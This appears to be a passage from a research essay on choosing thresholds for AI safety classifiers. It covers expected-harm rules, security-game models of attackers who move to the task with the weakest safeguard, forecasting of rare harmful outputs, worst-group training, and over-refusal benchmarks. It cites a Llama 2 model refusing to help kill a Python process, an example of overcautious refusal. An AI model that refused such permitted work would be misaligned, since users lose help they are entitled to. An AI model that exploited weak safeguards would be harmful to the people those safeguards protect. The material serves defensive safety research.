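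### How severity moves the threshold

Suppose a request has probability p of being harmful. Let F be the cost of blocking it if it is harmless, let H be the harm from answering it if it is harmful, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking then has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and answering has an expected cost of pH, so blocking is cheaper when

p > F / (F + H)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule for any decision between two options where the two possible mistakes have different costs. In one example, a bank must approve or refuse a card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the whole amount, and approving an honest one earns it 2%. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing an honest one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment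 if the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it exceeds about 2%.

The same reasoning gives a chatbot different thresholds for different tasks. If a wrongful block does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, the developer should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If a miss does 9,999 units of harm, the threshold is 0.01%, and the developer should block a kind of request even if only one in 5,000 is harmful. A deliberate safety margin can therefore result from ordinary expected-harm reasoning with a large H. F can't be left out of the formula, because if wrongful blocks did no harm, the threshold would be zero and the developer should block everything.

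The rule applies to probabilities, and a classifier's score usually isn't one. Developers often train classifiers on samples with far more harmful requests than real traffic contains. Elkan shows how to correct for this if harmful requests look the same in both places and harmless ones do too. In terms of odds, the correction is

new odds = old odds × (new base odds ÷ old base odds)

Suppose a classifier trained on an even mix of harmful and harmless requests reports a 99% chance of harm, or odds of 99 to 1. On a task where 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the corrected odds are 99 to 9,999, a probability just under 1%. If missing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should let this request through. If it is 9,999 times as bad, the developer should block every request that the classifier scores above 50%, including this one. The same cutoff is right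 for a task where 1 request in 100 is harmful and a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful block, because the cutoff stays the same when harm is a hundred times rarer and about a hundred times worse.

An average that includes severity can be very strict. In the earlier example of one filter on two tasks, tightening the filter cut the miss rate from 5% to 0.5% but raised the false-positive rate from 0.5% to 5%. With 1% of traffic on the riskier task, this adds about 45,000 wrongful blocks per million requests and stops about nine more harmful requests, half of them on the riskier task. If every miss counts as much as 99 wrongful blocks, tightening adds about 50 times as much harm as it prevents, so the average rule rejects it. But if a miss on the riskier task counts as much as more than 9,900 wrongful blocks, the average rule selects the tighter filter for all requests, including the 99% that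 belong to the other task.

Two developers who both use the average rule can therefore disagree as sharply as one who uses the average rule and one who uses the worst-case rule, if their estimates of H differ enough. H is the size of the possible damage multiplied by the chance that this particular answer causes it, which depends on whether the person would act on the answer, would succeed, and would have failed without it. If the damage is 10 billion units and the chance is one in a million, H is 10,000 and the cutoff is about 0.01%. If the chance is one in 100 million, H is 100 and the cutoff is about 1%. Estimates can easily differ this much because nobody can measure such small chances directly.

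Uncertainty about H also lowers the cutoff. If a developer thinks H is probably 100 but sees a 10% chance that it is 100,000, the expected value is 10,090 and the cutoff is about 0.01%, roughly a hundredth of what it would be if H were certainly 100. This is a sound use of the average rule, but it makes the cutoff depend heavily on a speculative estimate. A critic can fairly ask where the 10% came from, since a 0.1% chance would give an expected value of about 200 and a cutoff of about 0.5%.

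### Accidents and attacks

If someone asks about combining two medicines and gets a dangerous answer, that is an accident. Accidents happen in proportion to traffic, so the right way to add up the risks of accidents is to weight each task by its share of requests. But people seeking help with something harmful can choose the task where the safeguard is weakest.

Suppose three tasks are equally useful for causing the same harm, and a safeguard misses 1%, 2% and 20% of harmful requests on them. The table shows how often attackers succeed if they spread their requests evenly across the tasks and if they all move to the task where the safeguard misses the most.

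| Miss rates on the three tasks | Attackers spread evenly | Attackers who move |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 20% | 7.7% | 20% |
| 0%, 0%, 20% | 6.7% | 20% |
| 1%, 2%, 10% | 4.3% | 10% |

If attackers switch tasks, perfecting the safeguard on the first two tasks doesn't reduce their success, but halving the miss rate on the third halves it. Real safeguards have such weak spots. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that safeguards' effectiveness can vary hugely with the type of harmful request and the company that provides the model.

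Game theorists have studied this problem for physical security. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) surveys the standard model, in which a defender commits to a plan for protecting several targets, and an attacker observes the plan and then picks the target with the highest expected gain. Los Angeles International Airport has used such a model to schedule road checkpoints since 2007. In one of the survey's examples, a defender has two guards for four targets, and the best plan covers them 50%, 33%, 50% and 67% of the time. The attacker then expects to gain nothing from any of the four. If the defender moved cover from one target to another, the attacker would choose the target that lost it.

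In the model, if the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses and can see the defense, the attacker will always cause the largest loss available. The expected loss from attack then equals the maximum loss, so a developer who wants the lowest average has to minimize that maximum. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, note that when one side's gain is the other's loss and both sides may randomize, the best plan is the same whether or not the attacker sees it in advance.

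This is a narrower conclusion than the worst-case rule, because only the attackers' part of the loss behaves like a maximum. The whole loss per request is closer to

Σᵢ pᵢ [Aᵢ(s) + Bᵢ(s)] + r × maxᵢ [mᵢ(s) Hᵢ]

where Aᵢ is the harm from accidents on task i, Bᵢ is the cost of wrongful blocks, mᵢ is the miss rate, Hᵢ is the harm from a miss, and r is the share of requests that come from attackers who move. Students and programmers whom the safeguard blocks by mistake didn't choose their task for its weak safeguard, so their losses still belong in the average. If r is tiny and Hᵢ is moderate, the maximum barely affects the choice, and if Hᵢ is enormous, it can dominate.

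Attackers may also want something other than what the developer most fears. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that in deployed security games, one side's gain is not necessarily the other's loss. In their example, one guard protects three targets that appeal equally to the attacker but matter unequally to the defender. The defender should guard each target a third of the time to limit the attacker's best result, but 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 of the time to limit its own worst result. Similarly, if a developer's attackers mostly want money, tightening its virology safeguards might do little to reduce actual harm.

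Switching to a task with a weaker safeguard takes effort and knowledge, and it can expose the attacker. A weak safeguard on chemistry is little use to someone planning a fraud. An attacker also may not know which task has the weakest safeguard, and finding out means making failed attempts that the developer can see and punish by closing the account. Korzhyk and colleagues accept that some attackers will act without making the effort to get such information, and that others won't choose the best response to what they know.

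Sinha and colleagues describe models for such imperfect attackers, in which the chance of choosing a target falls smoothly as its protection improves. In one form, the chance is proportional to e^(wc + a), where c is the level of protection, a is the target's attractiveness and w is a negative number that measures how strongly protection deters attackers. In the three-task example, if the tasks are equally attractive and w is −10, about 76% of attackers choose the weakest task and 15.6% of attacks succeed. Perfecting the safeguard on the other two tasks raises the success rate slightly, to 15.7%, because a few more attackers then choose the weakest task. So the maximum risk can be a better guide than the average risk even when attackers are far from perfectly informed.

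Evidence from outside AI is mixed on how often attackers switch to another target or method when one is blocked. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programs, summarizes a review of five studies of the metal detectors and passenger screening that airports introduced in the early 1970s. Hijackings fell by about 6 per period, while other attacks such as bombings and hostage-taking rose by about 6.8, and the combined effect was not statistically significant. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make ordinary crimes harder to commit in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009). They concluded that crime seldom simply relocates, and that when it does, the increase elsewhere is usually smaller than the reduction where the measure was applied. The 2017 reprint of their review reports displacement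 in 26% of 574 observations.

Both findings come from settings quite different from chatbots. A chatbot user can move on more easily than a burglar, because typing another request takes less effort than traveling to a new neighborhood. But many people who send harmful requests may be curious or impulsive and give up when blocked, as many petty criminals seem to. The determined few are probably more like the hijackers, and H is also largest for them.

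Attackers can also move between products. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of cases in which the people OpenAI caught appeared to use several AI models, and its 2026 report of the same title adds that they may use different models at different stages of their work. If a rival's product would serve an attacker equally well and is less protected, a developer that tightens its own safeguard prevents less harm than one would estimate from the miss rate. The developer could reasonably lower its estimate of H for that reason, but if every company did so, none would have a reason to protect the people its users might harm.

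### Rare events and many requests

If each request has an independent probability e of causing a certain harm, the probability of at least one such event in n requests is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If each request has a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over 100 million requests, about 63% over a billion, and over 99.99% over 10 billion. Similarly, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model that gets a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, will produce one harmful output a day on average. People now send language models billions of queries a day, so developers may still need to plan for a failure they would call practically impossible in any one conversation.

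But scale does not by itself favor a stricter setting. A billion requests with a false-positive rate of 0.5% also mean about 5 million wrongful blocks. Multiplying the traffic by a thousand multiplies both sides of the average rule's comparison by a thousand, so the best threshold doesn't change. Scale matters more for what a developer can learn in advance, because a test of a few thousand requests can't distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance from zero. It also matters if one event would do irreversible damage, since later good results can't make up for it.

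The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent. Suppose instead that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having a hidden flaw that makes it fail on one request in a million, and that without the flaw it never fails. The chance of failure on any given request is still one in a billion, and the expected number of failures in a billion requests is still one. But the chance of seeing any failure is now only about 0.1%, and if failures occur, there will be about a thousand of them. If harms are simply added up, the average rule gives the same result in both cases. A developer who thinks that a thousand failures together would be more than a thousand times as bad as one should worry more about the hidden flaw. If present, the flaw is also easier to find before launch, because about 3 million test requests would reveal it 95% of the time, compared with about 3 billion for independent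 one-in-a-billion failures.

AI errors are likely to be correlated because every user gets the same model and classifier. If one attacker finds a weakness, others can learn to exploit it, and the failure rate on past traffic is then a poor guide to future failures.

### Forecasting from small tests

A test in which nothing went wrong can still show which requests came closest to going wrong. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to estimate risks at much larger scale. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so the paper defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. A request that the model refuses throughout a short test can still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

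Jones and colleagues then look only at the highest elicitation probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that one request in n reaches or exceeds. They find that −log Q(n) tends to fall as a power of n. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives some reason to expect this. They fit this relationship to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger n.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. The negative base-10 logarithms are 6 and 4, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the negative logarithm by two-thirds. The next two values are 2.67 and 1.78, so the riskiest of 100,000 requests should have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%. The chance of at least one bad answer is given by the earlier formula with (1 − e)ⁿ replaced by the product of (1 − eᵢ) over all the requests, where eᵢ is the elicitation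 probability of request i. Jones and colleagues found that this total can be high even when no single request is likely to produce the behavior.

In the main experiments, a model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 of these requests were compared with results for 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the data. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method, which matters because an underestimate can lead a developer to launch too soon.

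A factor of 50 is a large error for setting a threshold, but it is much better than treating a clean test as proof of zero risk. A bigger worry is how far these experiments are from real use. The largest simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, while going from 1,000 test requests to a billion real ones means extending the line by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend that far, but they did not check it against real outcomes at that scale. They also assumed that later requests come from the same distribution as the test and that adversaries don't adapt to the model, but attackers who move would adapt.

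Another weakness is that most of the forecasts measured the chance of one particular harmful answer, although many different answers could be equally dangerous. Angell and colleagues instead had a separate model judge the content of whole answers. They put 313 harmful queries to five fairly small open models. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% of the queries got a harmful reply when the researchers took only the model's most likely answer, but 74% got at least one harmful reply when they sampled 10,000 answers per query. Some models that looked safer than others with one answer per query looked less safe with thousands of answers. They also found that innocent rewording could change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of a whole task.

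Newer methods make it easier to measure rare failures directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents direct measurement as a complement to Jones and colleagues' forecasts, which predict when failures will begin to appear as use grows. Direct measurement gives a more precise estimate of the probability of one specified event. But that probability still depends on which requests people send. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) measured how often 12 models produce extremely long answers, and how often 10 of them produce endlessly repetitive ones. The probabilities varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, and the researchers warn against treating them as estimates of how common these behaviors are in real use.

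A developer who must choose one setting for many tasks needs a separate forecast for each dangerous task. If virology is 1% of traffic, a mixed sample of 1,000 requests contains only about ten virology requests, and a curve fitted to the sample's ten riskiest requests may describe some other task.

### When the average is enough

The researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for when average performance is all that matters. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI system's decisions. If the system starts to behave badly in such a situation, its developers can collect new data and retrain it before the damage adds up. They can learn from difficult cases as they occur, so they don't need to anticipate every one.

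Christiano states the goal as a bound on how much worse the system does than an ideal one over T decisions:

total shortfall = O(ρk√T)

Here ρ is the most that one decision can matter, k is the number of decisions that pass before retraining takes effect, T is the total number of decisions, and O( ) means "up to a constant factor". Suppose ρ is 1, k is 1,000 and T is a billion. Ignoring the constant, the shortfall is about 32 million units, or 0.03 per decision. If one decision can matter by 10,000 units, the shortfall could be about 316 per decision, which is too large to be a useful guarantee for a product whose ordinary answers are worth about 1 unit each. The bound has also been proved only for convex losses. Christiano argues that something similar should hold for neural networks, but he doesn't prove it.

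Christiano's distinction between low and high stakes was about training AI systems, but it fits safeguards well. Severity corresponds to ρ. When attackers move, the inputs change, which does limited damage if the developer can respond quickly. Large scale even helps, because the shortfall per decision shrinks as decisions accumulate. Wrongly blocking a coding question is low-stakes because no single block matters much, users complain, and the developer can loosen the filter the next week. Missing a request that helps someone cause an epidemic is high-stakes. When one setting serves both tasks, the deployment as a whole is high-stakes, even though nearly all of its decisions are low-stakes.

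His argument also holds only if the developer notices mistakes. Wrongful blocks usually produce complaints, but a miss may leave no trace until someone acts on the answer, so k can be very large for misses even if retraining takes only a day. Low stakes also don't guarantee safety, since Christiano describes a world that deteriorates through thousands of small changes, none of which people can understand.

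### When to assume the worst

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris collects the reasons people give for assuming that things will go as badly as they could, and argues that people often confuse them. For safeguards, the reason that most directly supports looking at the maximum risk is that someone is optimizing against you. Even if only a tiny share of possible requests would get through, that is not reassuring when an adversary is searching for them. Shlegeris says a critic would have to show either that nobody is searching, or that harmful possibilities don't exist or are too hard to find. This matches the argument from security games, and pointing to the effort attackers need to move is one way to meet his challenge.

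Most of his other reasons keep the average rule and change its inputs. If most of the possibilities are bad, a bad outcome is likely, and the calculation should include that probability. People tend to plan too optimistically, which is a reason to raise estimates of the miss rate or of H. Shlegeris also discusses cases with many improbable ways to fail. If each of a hundred independent failures has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is about 63%, so the developer should count them all, whereas the worst-case rule would count only the worst.

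Cryptographers have another reason, since a method that works when an eavesdropper reads every message also works when nobody is listening. This is a good argument for designing a classifier to withstand strong attacks, but not for using a strict threshold on every task, because a threshold that is right for a heavily attacked task wrongly blocks people on a safe one. Shlegeris also mentions directing effort to where it makes the most difference, but that bears on how a safety team should spend its time, not on how many students its filter should block.

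A reply on the Alignment Forum copy of the post adds that the worst case is often far easier to think about than a realistic one. This also applies to safeguards, since a developer who looks only at the worst task doesn't have to estimate the mix of tasks. But while this makes the developer's job easier, it subjects users on every other task to extra blocks.

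## Experiments that train models for the worst-off group or task

A developer can apply the average rule or the worst-case rule when training a model, as well as when choosing among finished settings. Researchers usually train a model to minimize its average loss. Some have instead minimized its loss on the worst-off group or task and compared the results. These experiments measure how much the worst-off group gains and how much the others lose, which nobody can work out from decision theory alone.

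### The group algorithm

Training consists of many small updates. At each one, a program measures the model's loss on a few examples and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to reduce that loss. Every example normally counts equally, so a group with 1% of the data has little influence. Group DRO, which minimizes the largest loss over predefined groups, changes the groups' weights as training goes on. The version that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* works as follows:

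1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it and measure the model's loss on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the model on the example, in proportion to the group's new weight.
5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose three groups have losses of 1, 2 and 4, η is 0.5, and the program draws from each group once. The weights go from one-third each to about 14%, 23% and 63%. If the third group's loss later drops below the others', its weight shrinks. An earlier algorithm switched to whichever group was worst at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Training with their own algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

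### Why large networks needed regularization

Sagawa and colleagues used three datasets in which a clue usually points to the right answer but sometimes misleads. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photos show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to identify whether a celebrity is blond, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain words such as "never". The smallest group is the 1,521 pairs, out of 206,175, in which the second sentence contains such a word but does follow from the first.

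At first, group DRO helped little. The networks were large enough to fit nearly all the training examples, including the rare ones, so no group had much loss left to reduce. On new examples, the ordinary models were right 97.3% of the time on Waterbirds but only 60.0% of the time on its worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 76.9% on Waterbirds and left it at 41.1% on CelebA.

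The method worked once the researchers added strong regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly, for example by penalizing large parameters or stopping training early. With a strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% under group DRO and 21.3% under ordinary training. On CelebA it was 86.7% under group DRO and 37.8% under ordinary training. The penalty didn't help on MultiNLI, but stopping early did, with 77.7% under group DRO and 66.0% under ordinary training.

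Regularization alone had lowered the ordinary Waterbirds model's accuracy on its worst group from 60.0% to 21.3%. A model that can't fit everything has to get some examples wrong, and under the average rule these were mostly the rare ones. This finding probably matters most for safeguards, because a threshold is a single number that can't suit every task. The choice of rule should therefore make a large difference to where the threshold is set.

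### The cost to the average, and a simpler method

Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with simple rebalancing, which draws examples equally often from every group throughout training. The table shows accuracy on new examples after they tuned each method for its worst group.

| Dataset | Ordinary training: average / worst group | Rebalancing: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
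|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On Waterbirds, the overall error rate more than doubled, from 3.0% to 6.5%, so someone who cared only about the total number of mistakes would reject the trade.

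Rebalancing achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets. On MultiNLI it did worse than ordinary training on both measures, apparently because it gave the rare group too much weight. Rebalancing sets weights by group size, on the assumption that the smallest groups need the most help, while group DRO sets them by the groups' losses. If the losses were convex, some fixed set of weights would in theory do as well as group DRO, for the same reason that a least favorable mix exists. Sagawa and colleagues show that such weights may not exist for nonconvex losses, such as those of neural networks. Even when they do exist, finding them requires solving the worst-case problem first.

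### Training without group labels

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and labeling them all is expensive. Just Train Twice, a method from Liu and colleagues, uses a model's mistakes instead. It trains an ordinary model briefly, lists the training examples that model gets wrong, and then trains a second model on data in which those examples are repeated many times. On the Waterbirds dataset, the error list included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of the list but 1.2% of the training data.

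Liu and colleagues tested the method on the same three datasets and on CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. On average, it improved worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points over ordinary training and closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. This share ranged from about half on MultiNLI to nearly all on CivilComments. Average accuracy was typically 4.2 points below that of the best method on each dataset, and on CelebA it fell from 95.6% to 88.0%.

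The method still needs some group labels for tuning. When the researchers tuned it for average accuracy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below the 72.6% from ordinary training. Tuning with 119 labeled photos was enough to avoid this drop, but tuning with half as many was not. So a developer could save most of the labeling cost but would still have to know which groups to check.

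The tail average also needs no group labels, but it did worse as a training goal. It raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 75.9% on Waterbirds and from 67.9% to 68.0% on MultiNLI, though the gain on CelebA was larger (47.2% to 64.4%). This seems to be because the worst fraction of examples changes after every update. On Waterbirds, it sometimes included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. Just Train Twice had the same problem when Liu and colleagues made it refresh its error list often. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with a new list every 10 passes through the data and 88.6% with a new list every 50. The problem comes from training a network, so it doesn't count against using the tail average to compare settings whose losses are already known.

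On CivilComments, just balancing toxic and non-toxic comments gave about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO. Simple rebalancing matched or came close to group DRO on three of the four datasets, so it is sensible to try first, provided someone checks each group afterwards.

### Groups that training can't help

Group DRO keeps adding weight to an outlier group that no model can handle, for instance because its examples are mislabeled. Soma and colleagues discuss averaging over the worst few groups instead, which caps each group's weight. With ten groups and an average over the worst three, no group can have more than a third of the weight. If there are only one or two groups that training can't help, the worst three still include at least one that it can.

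The drawback is that the cap applies to every group, whether hopeless or merely difficult. If recognizing dangerous virology requests is hard but possible, a developer may want to give that task more than a third of the weight. But the developer can't tell from losses alone whether a group is hopeless or just difficult.

### Language models and robots

Recent work has run into similar problems when training one model for several tasks. In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) started from GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that earn higher rewards more likely. They trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on number puzzles, logic puzzles and a task in which it must infer a rule from examples. Under ordinary training, the model got good at the number puzzles but lagged on the other two tasks.

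Strict worst-task training failed differently. It gave nearly all the weight to whichever task was currently worst, switched abruptly when another became worse, and gave the number puzzles almost no weight for long periods. Ramesh and colleagues fixed this by also giving weight to tasks that were improving slowly, with an adjustable parameter to set how much the worst task counted.

They also found that a task's weight didn't always match its real influence. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if all the sampled answers earn the same reward, and this happened much more often on the rule-inference task than on the logic puzzles. The rule-inference task therefore had less influence than its weight implied until the researchers began replacing those prompts.

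With three tasks, their method beat every alternative by at least 6 points on the worst task without losing average accuracy. They then trained on nine tasks, made up of easy, medium and hard versions of the original three. The variant that most favored the worst task beat standard GRPO by 16 points on that task, and beat DAPO, a stronger method, by 6. But average accuracy fell as the emphasis on the worst task increased.

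Training that favors hard examples can raise average performance. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) grouped about 14,100 reasoning problems by how often the model currently solved them. They then gave more weight to groups with high losses or, in a separate method, let the model make more attempts at harder problems. Across three model sizes, the share of test problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 9% to 13% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary GRPO training. These figures are averages over all problems, so they don't show how the worst group did, but they suggest that ordinary training wastes effort on problems the model can already solve. A developer who moves a threshold has no such wasted effort to recover, so it is harder to protect one task without making results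 on others worse.

In work on simulated robots, Corrado, Huang and Hanna (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling*, give priority to the tasks on which an agent is furthest from a target score. The target is ideally the best score anyone could achieve, so this gap is a form of regret, and their method is closer to minimax regret than to the worst-case rule. They give three reasons for not putting all the weight on the largest gap:

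- Training becomes unstable when a different task becomes the worst.
- The agent may make no progress on the other tasks.
- The program collects too little data on the neglected tasks to know how the agent is doing on them.

The last reason applies to safeguards too, since a developer who studies only the most dangerous task won't notice when another one gets worse. Corrado and colleagues limit how far the task weights can move from equal. On standard sets of 10 and 50 robot tasks, their agents learned from less data and did better on the worst task than agents trained with existing methods for choosing tasks.

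*AdNanny* (2026) describes a commercial use of the idea, a language model for advertising that gets more training on tasks where its test scores are low. Each task's weight is proportional to (1 − score)^α, where α is at least 1. With α = 2, a task with a score of 0.6 gets 16 times the weight of one with a score of 0.9.

Researchers have also adapted preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. The survey *RLHF* (2025) describes a version that gives more weight to demographic groups whose preferences the model fits badly. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) addresses the possibility that users' preferences differ from those in the training data. If most people in the data share one pattern of preferences, ordinary training favors the answers they like, so its method trains for a range of patterns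 instead.

### Safety on tasks outside the training set

These methods give no assurance about tasks that the developer left out, and Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method. The limit matters more if safe behavior doesn't carry over easily from familiar tasks to new ones. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) that it often doesn't, and that safety can be harder to carry over than ability.

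The researchers compared students that had learned by imitating either a teacher that did its tasks safely or one that did the same tasks without regard to safety. They measured how far each student's actions differed from its teacher's, both on tasks the student had trained on and on new ones.

Their theorem concerns a simple system that evolves by

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + D wₜ

where x is the system's state, u is the agent's action, w is a disturbance, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. A task is a matrix Q that sets the penalty for each kind of deviation from zero, and another matrix, R, sets the cost of acting. For each task the best action is u = K(Q)x, so learning to handle every task means learning the function K. The unsafe teacher uses the K that is best for random disturbances, and the safe teacher uses the K that is best against the worst disturbances of a given total size.

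The Lipschitz constant of a function, written Lip, is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. If K has a large one, two similar tasks may need very different actions, which makes it hard to learn from examples. Slutzky and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions,

Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_unsafe)

Here ‖ ‖ is the size of a matrix, and α, which is at most 1, measures how closely the extremes of A, B and R line up. One simulation used ‖B‖ = 0.5, ‖R⁻¹‖ = 1 and α = 0.9. If ‖A‖ is 0.05, so the system's state fades quickly, the safe function's constant must be at least 4.9 times the unsafe one's. If ‖A‖ is 0.3, the factor is only 0.81, so the theorem doesn't establish which constant is larger. But the safe constant was consistently larger in the simulations, even when the theorem's conditions didn't hold.

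Moving a flying robot's destination slightly may barely change the direct route but force the safe route to the other side of an obstacle. Slutzky and colleagues tested a simulated quadcopter, a small aircraft with four rotors. One safe teacher avoided 25 forbidden cubes, and another coped with a hostile force of up to 20% of the aircraft's weight. The students learned from flights to 30 destinations and were then tested on 10 new ones.

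The last experiment involved a language model agent that created and updated records in customer-management software. The teacher was GPT-5.2, with or without safety rules in its instructions. For example, the rules required it to tell the user before saving personal information and to give a warning before entering a phone number that didn't have exactly ten digits. The student, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, learned from 24 kinds of task and was tested on 6 new ones. It never saw the rules, so it had to learn them from the teacher's actions.

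| Experiment | Teacher | Error on seen tasks | Error on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| Linear system | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoiding cubes | 0.61 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, resisting the force | 0.71 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Customer management | Safe | 16.5% | 25.9% |
| Customer management | Unsafe | 15.8% | 16.9% |

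For the linear system and the quadcopter, the error is the squared difference between the student's action and the teacher's, divided by the squared size of the teacher's action and multiplied by 10,000. For customer management, it is the share of the student's actions that didn't exactly match the teacher's.

On seen tasks, the students of safe teachers did nearly as well as the students of unsafe ones, so a developer who tested only those tasks would have found little wrong. On unseen tasks, the students of safe teachers made much larger errors. Testing ability alone would also have been misleading, because the agent trained on customer-management tasks without regard to safety did almost as well on new ones. This is the main reason to think that good safety results on tested tasks are weak evidence of safety on untested ones.

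The size of the problem is less clear. The largest quadcopter error in the table is only about 2% of the squared size of the teacher's action, which may or may not be enough to steer the aircraft into a cube. The customer-management test counted a correct warning as an error if it used different words, which may explain part of the gap. The student was also small and learned only by imitation. A company would normally put such rules in the model's instructions, and rules that a model can read may carry over to new tasks better than behavior it learned by imitation.

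Even so, a developer who applies the worst-case rule to a list of tested tasks may have missed the real worst case. A prudent developer would assume a higher miss rate on untested tasks, but the experiments don't show how much higher. For the students of safe teachers, the error on unseen tasks was about 1.6 times the error on seen tasks in customer management and nearly 1,900 times in the linear system.

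### From accuracy to harm

Most of these experiments measured accuracy, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on logic puzzles and 95% of the time when deciding whether to answer virology requests. Training to raise the lowest accuracy would focus on the puzzles. But if a mistake causes 1 unit of harm on a puzzle and an average of 1,000 units on a virology request, the expected harm per request is 0.3 units for puzzles and 50 for virology, so training should focus on virology. The group algorithm can use harm as its loss just as easily, but its choice of task then depends on the same uncertain severity estimates a developer needs to set a threshold. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether the virology mistakes are misses or wrongful blocks.

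The group experiments also had no attackers, so worst-group accuracy measured this way may be higher than accuracy against people who search for a safeguard's weaknesses.

The evidence on how training goals affect rare groups carries over best to safeguards. A model trained under the average rule can have an excellent overall score and still fail on a rare group more than half the time. Training that favors the group can fix much of this while lowering average accuracy modestly. Ramesh et al. and Corrado et al. both softened the strict worst-case rule to make it usable for training. A developer could use such methods on a safety classifier before setting its threshold. If the classifier's error rates then differed less from task to task, a single threshold would fit the tasks better, although the tasks would still differ in severity and base rate.

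## Tests of over-refusal, task by task

To apply any of the rules for choosing a setting, a developer needs to know how often that setting blocks harmless requests on each task. Researchers estimate this by collecting harmless prompts that look dangerous, giving them to a model and having a judge label each answer. The judge can be a person, a program that searches for phrases such as "I cannot help", or another language model. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts the model refuses. Many tests also include harmful prompts, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

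Most of this work builds on two collections of prompts. Paul Röttger and colleagues released XSTest in 2023, with 250 safe prompts in ten categories. One is a question about how to kill a Python process. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, quote a Llama 2 model that refused to help harm "any living being, including a Python process". In 2024 Justin Cui and colleagues released OR-Bench, with 80,000 prompts that language models generated. XSTest's prompts are more clearly harmless because people wrote and checked them one by one, but 25 per category are too few to compare subjects reliably. OR-Bench has enough for that, though some prompts labeled harmless may not be.

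### Twenty-one models on the same prompts

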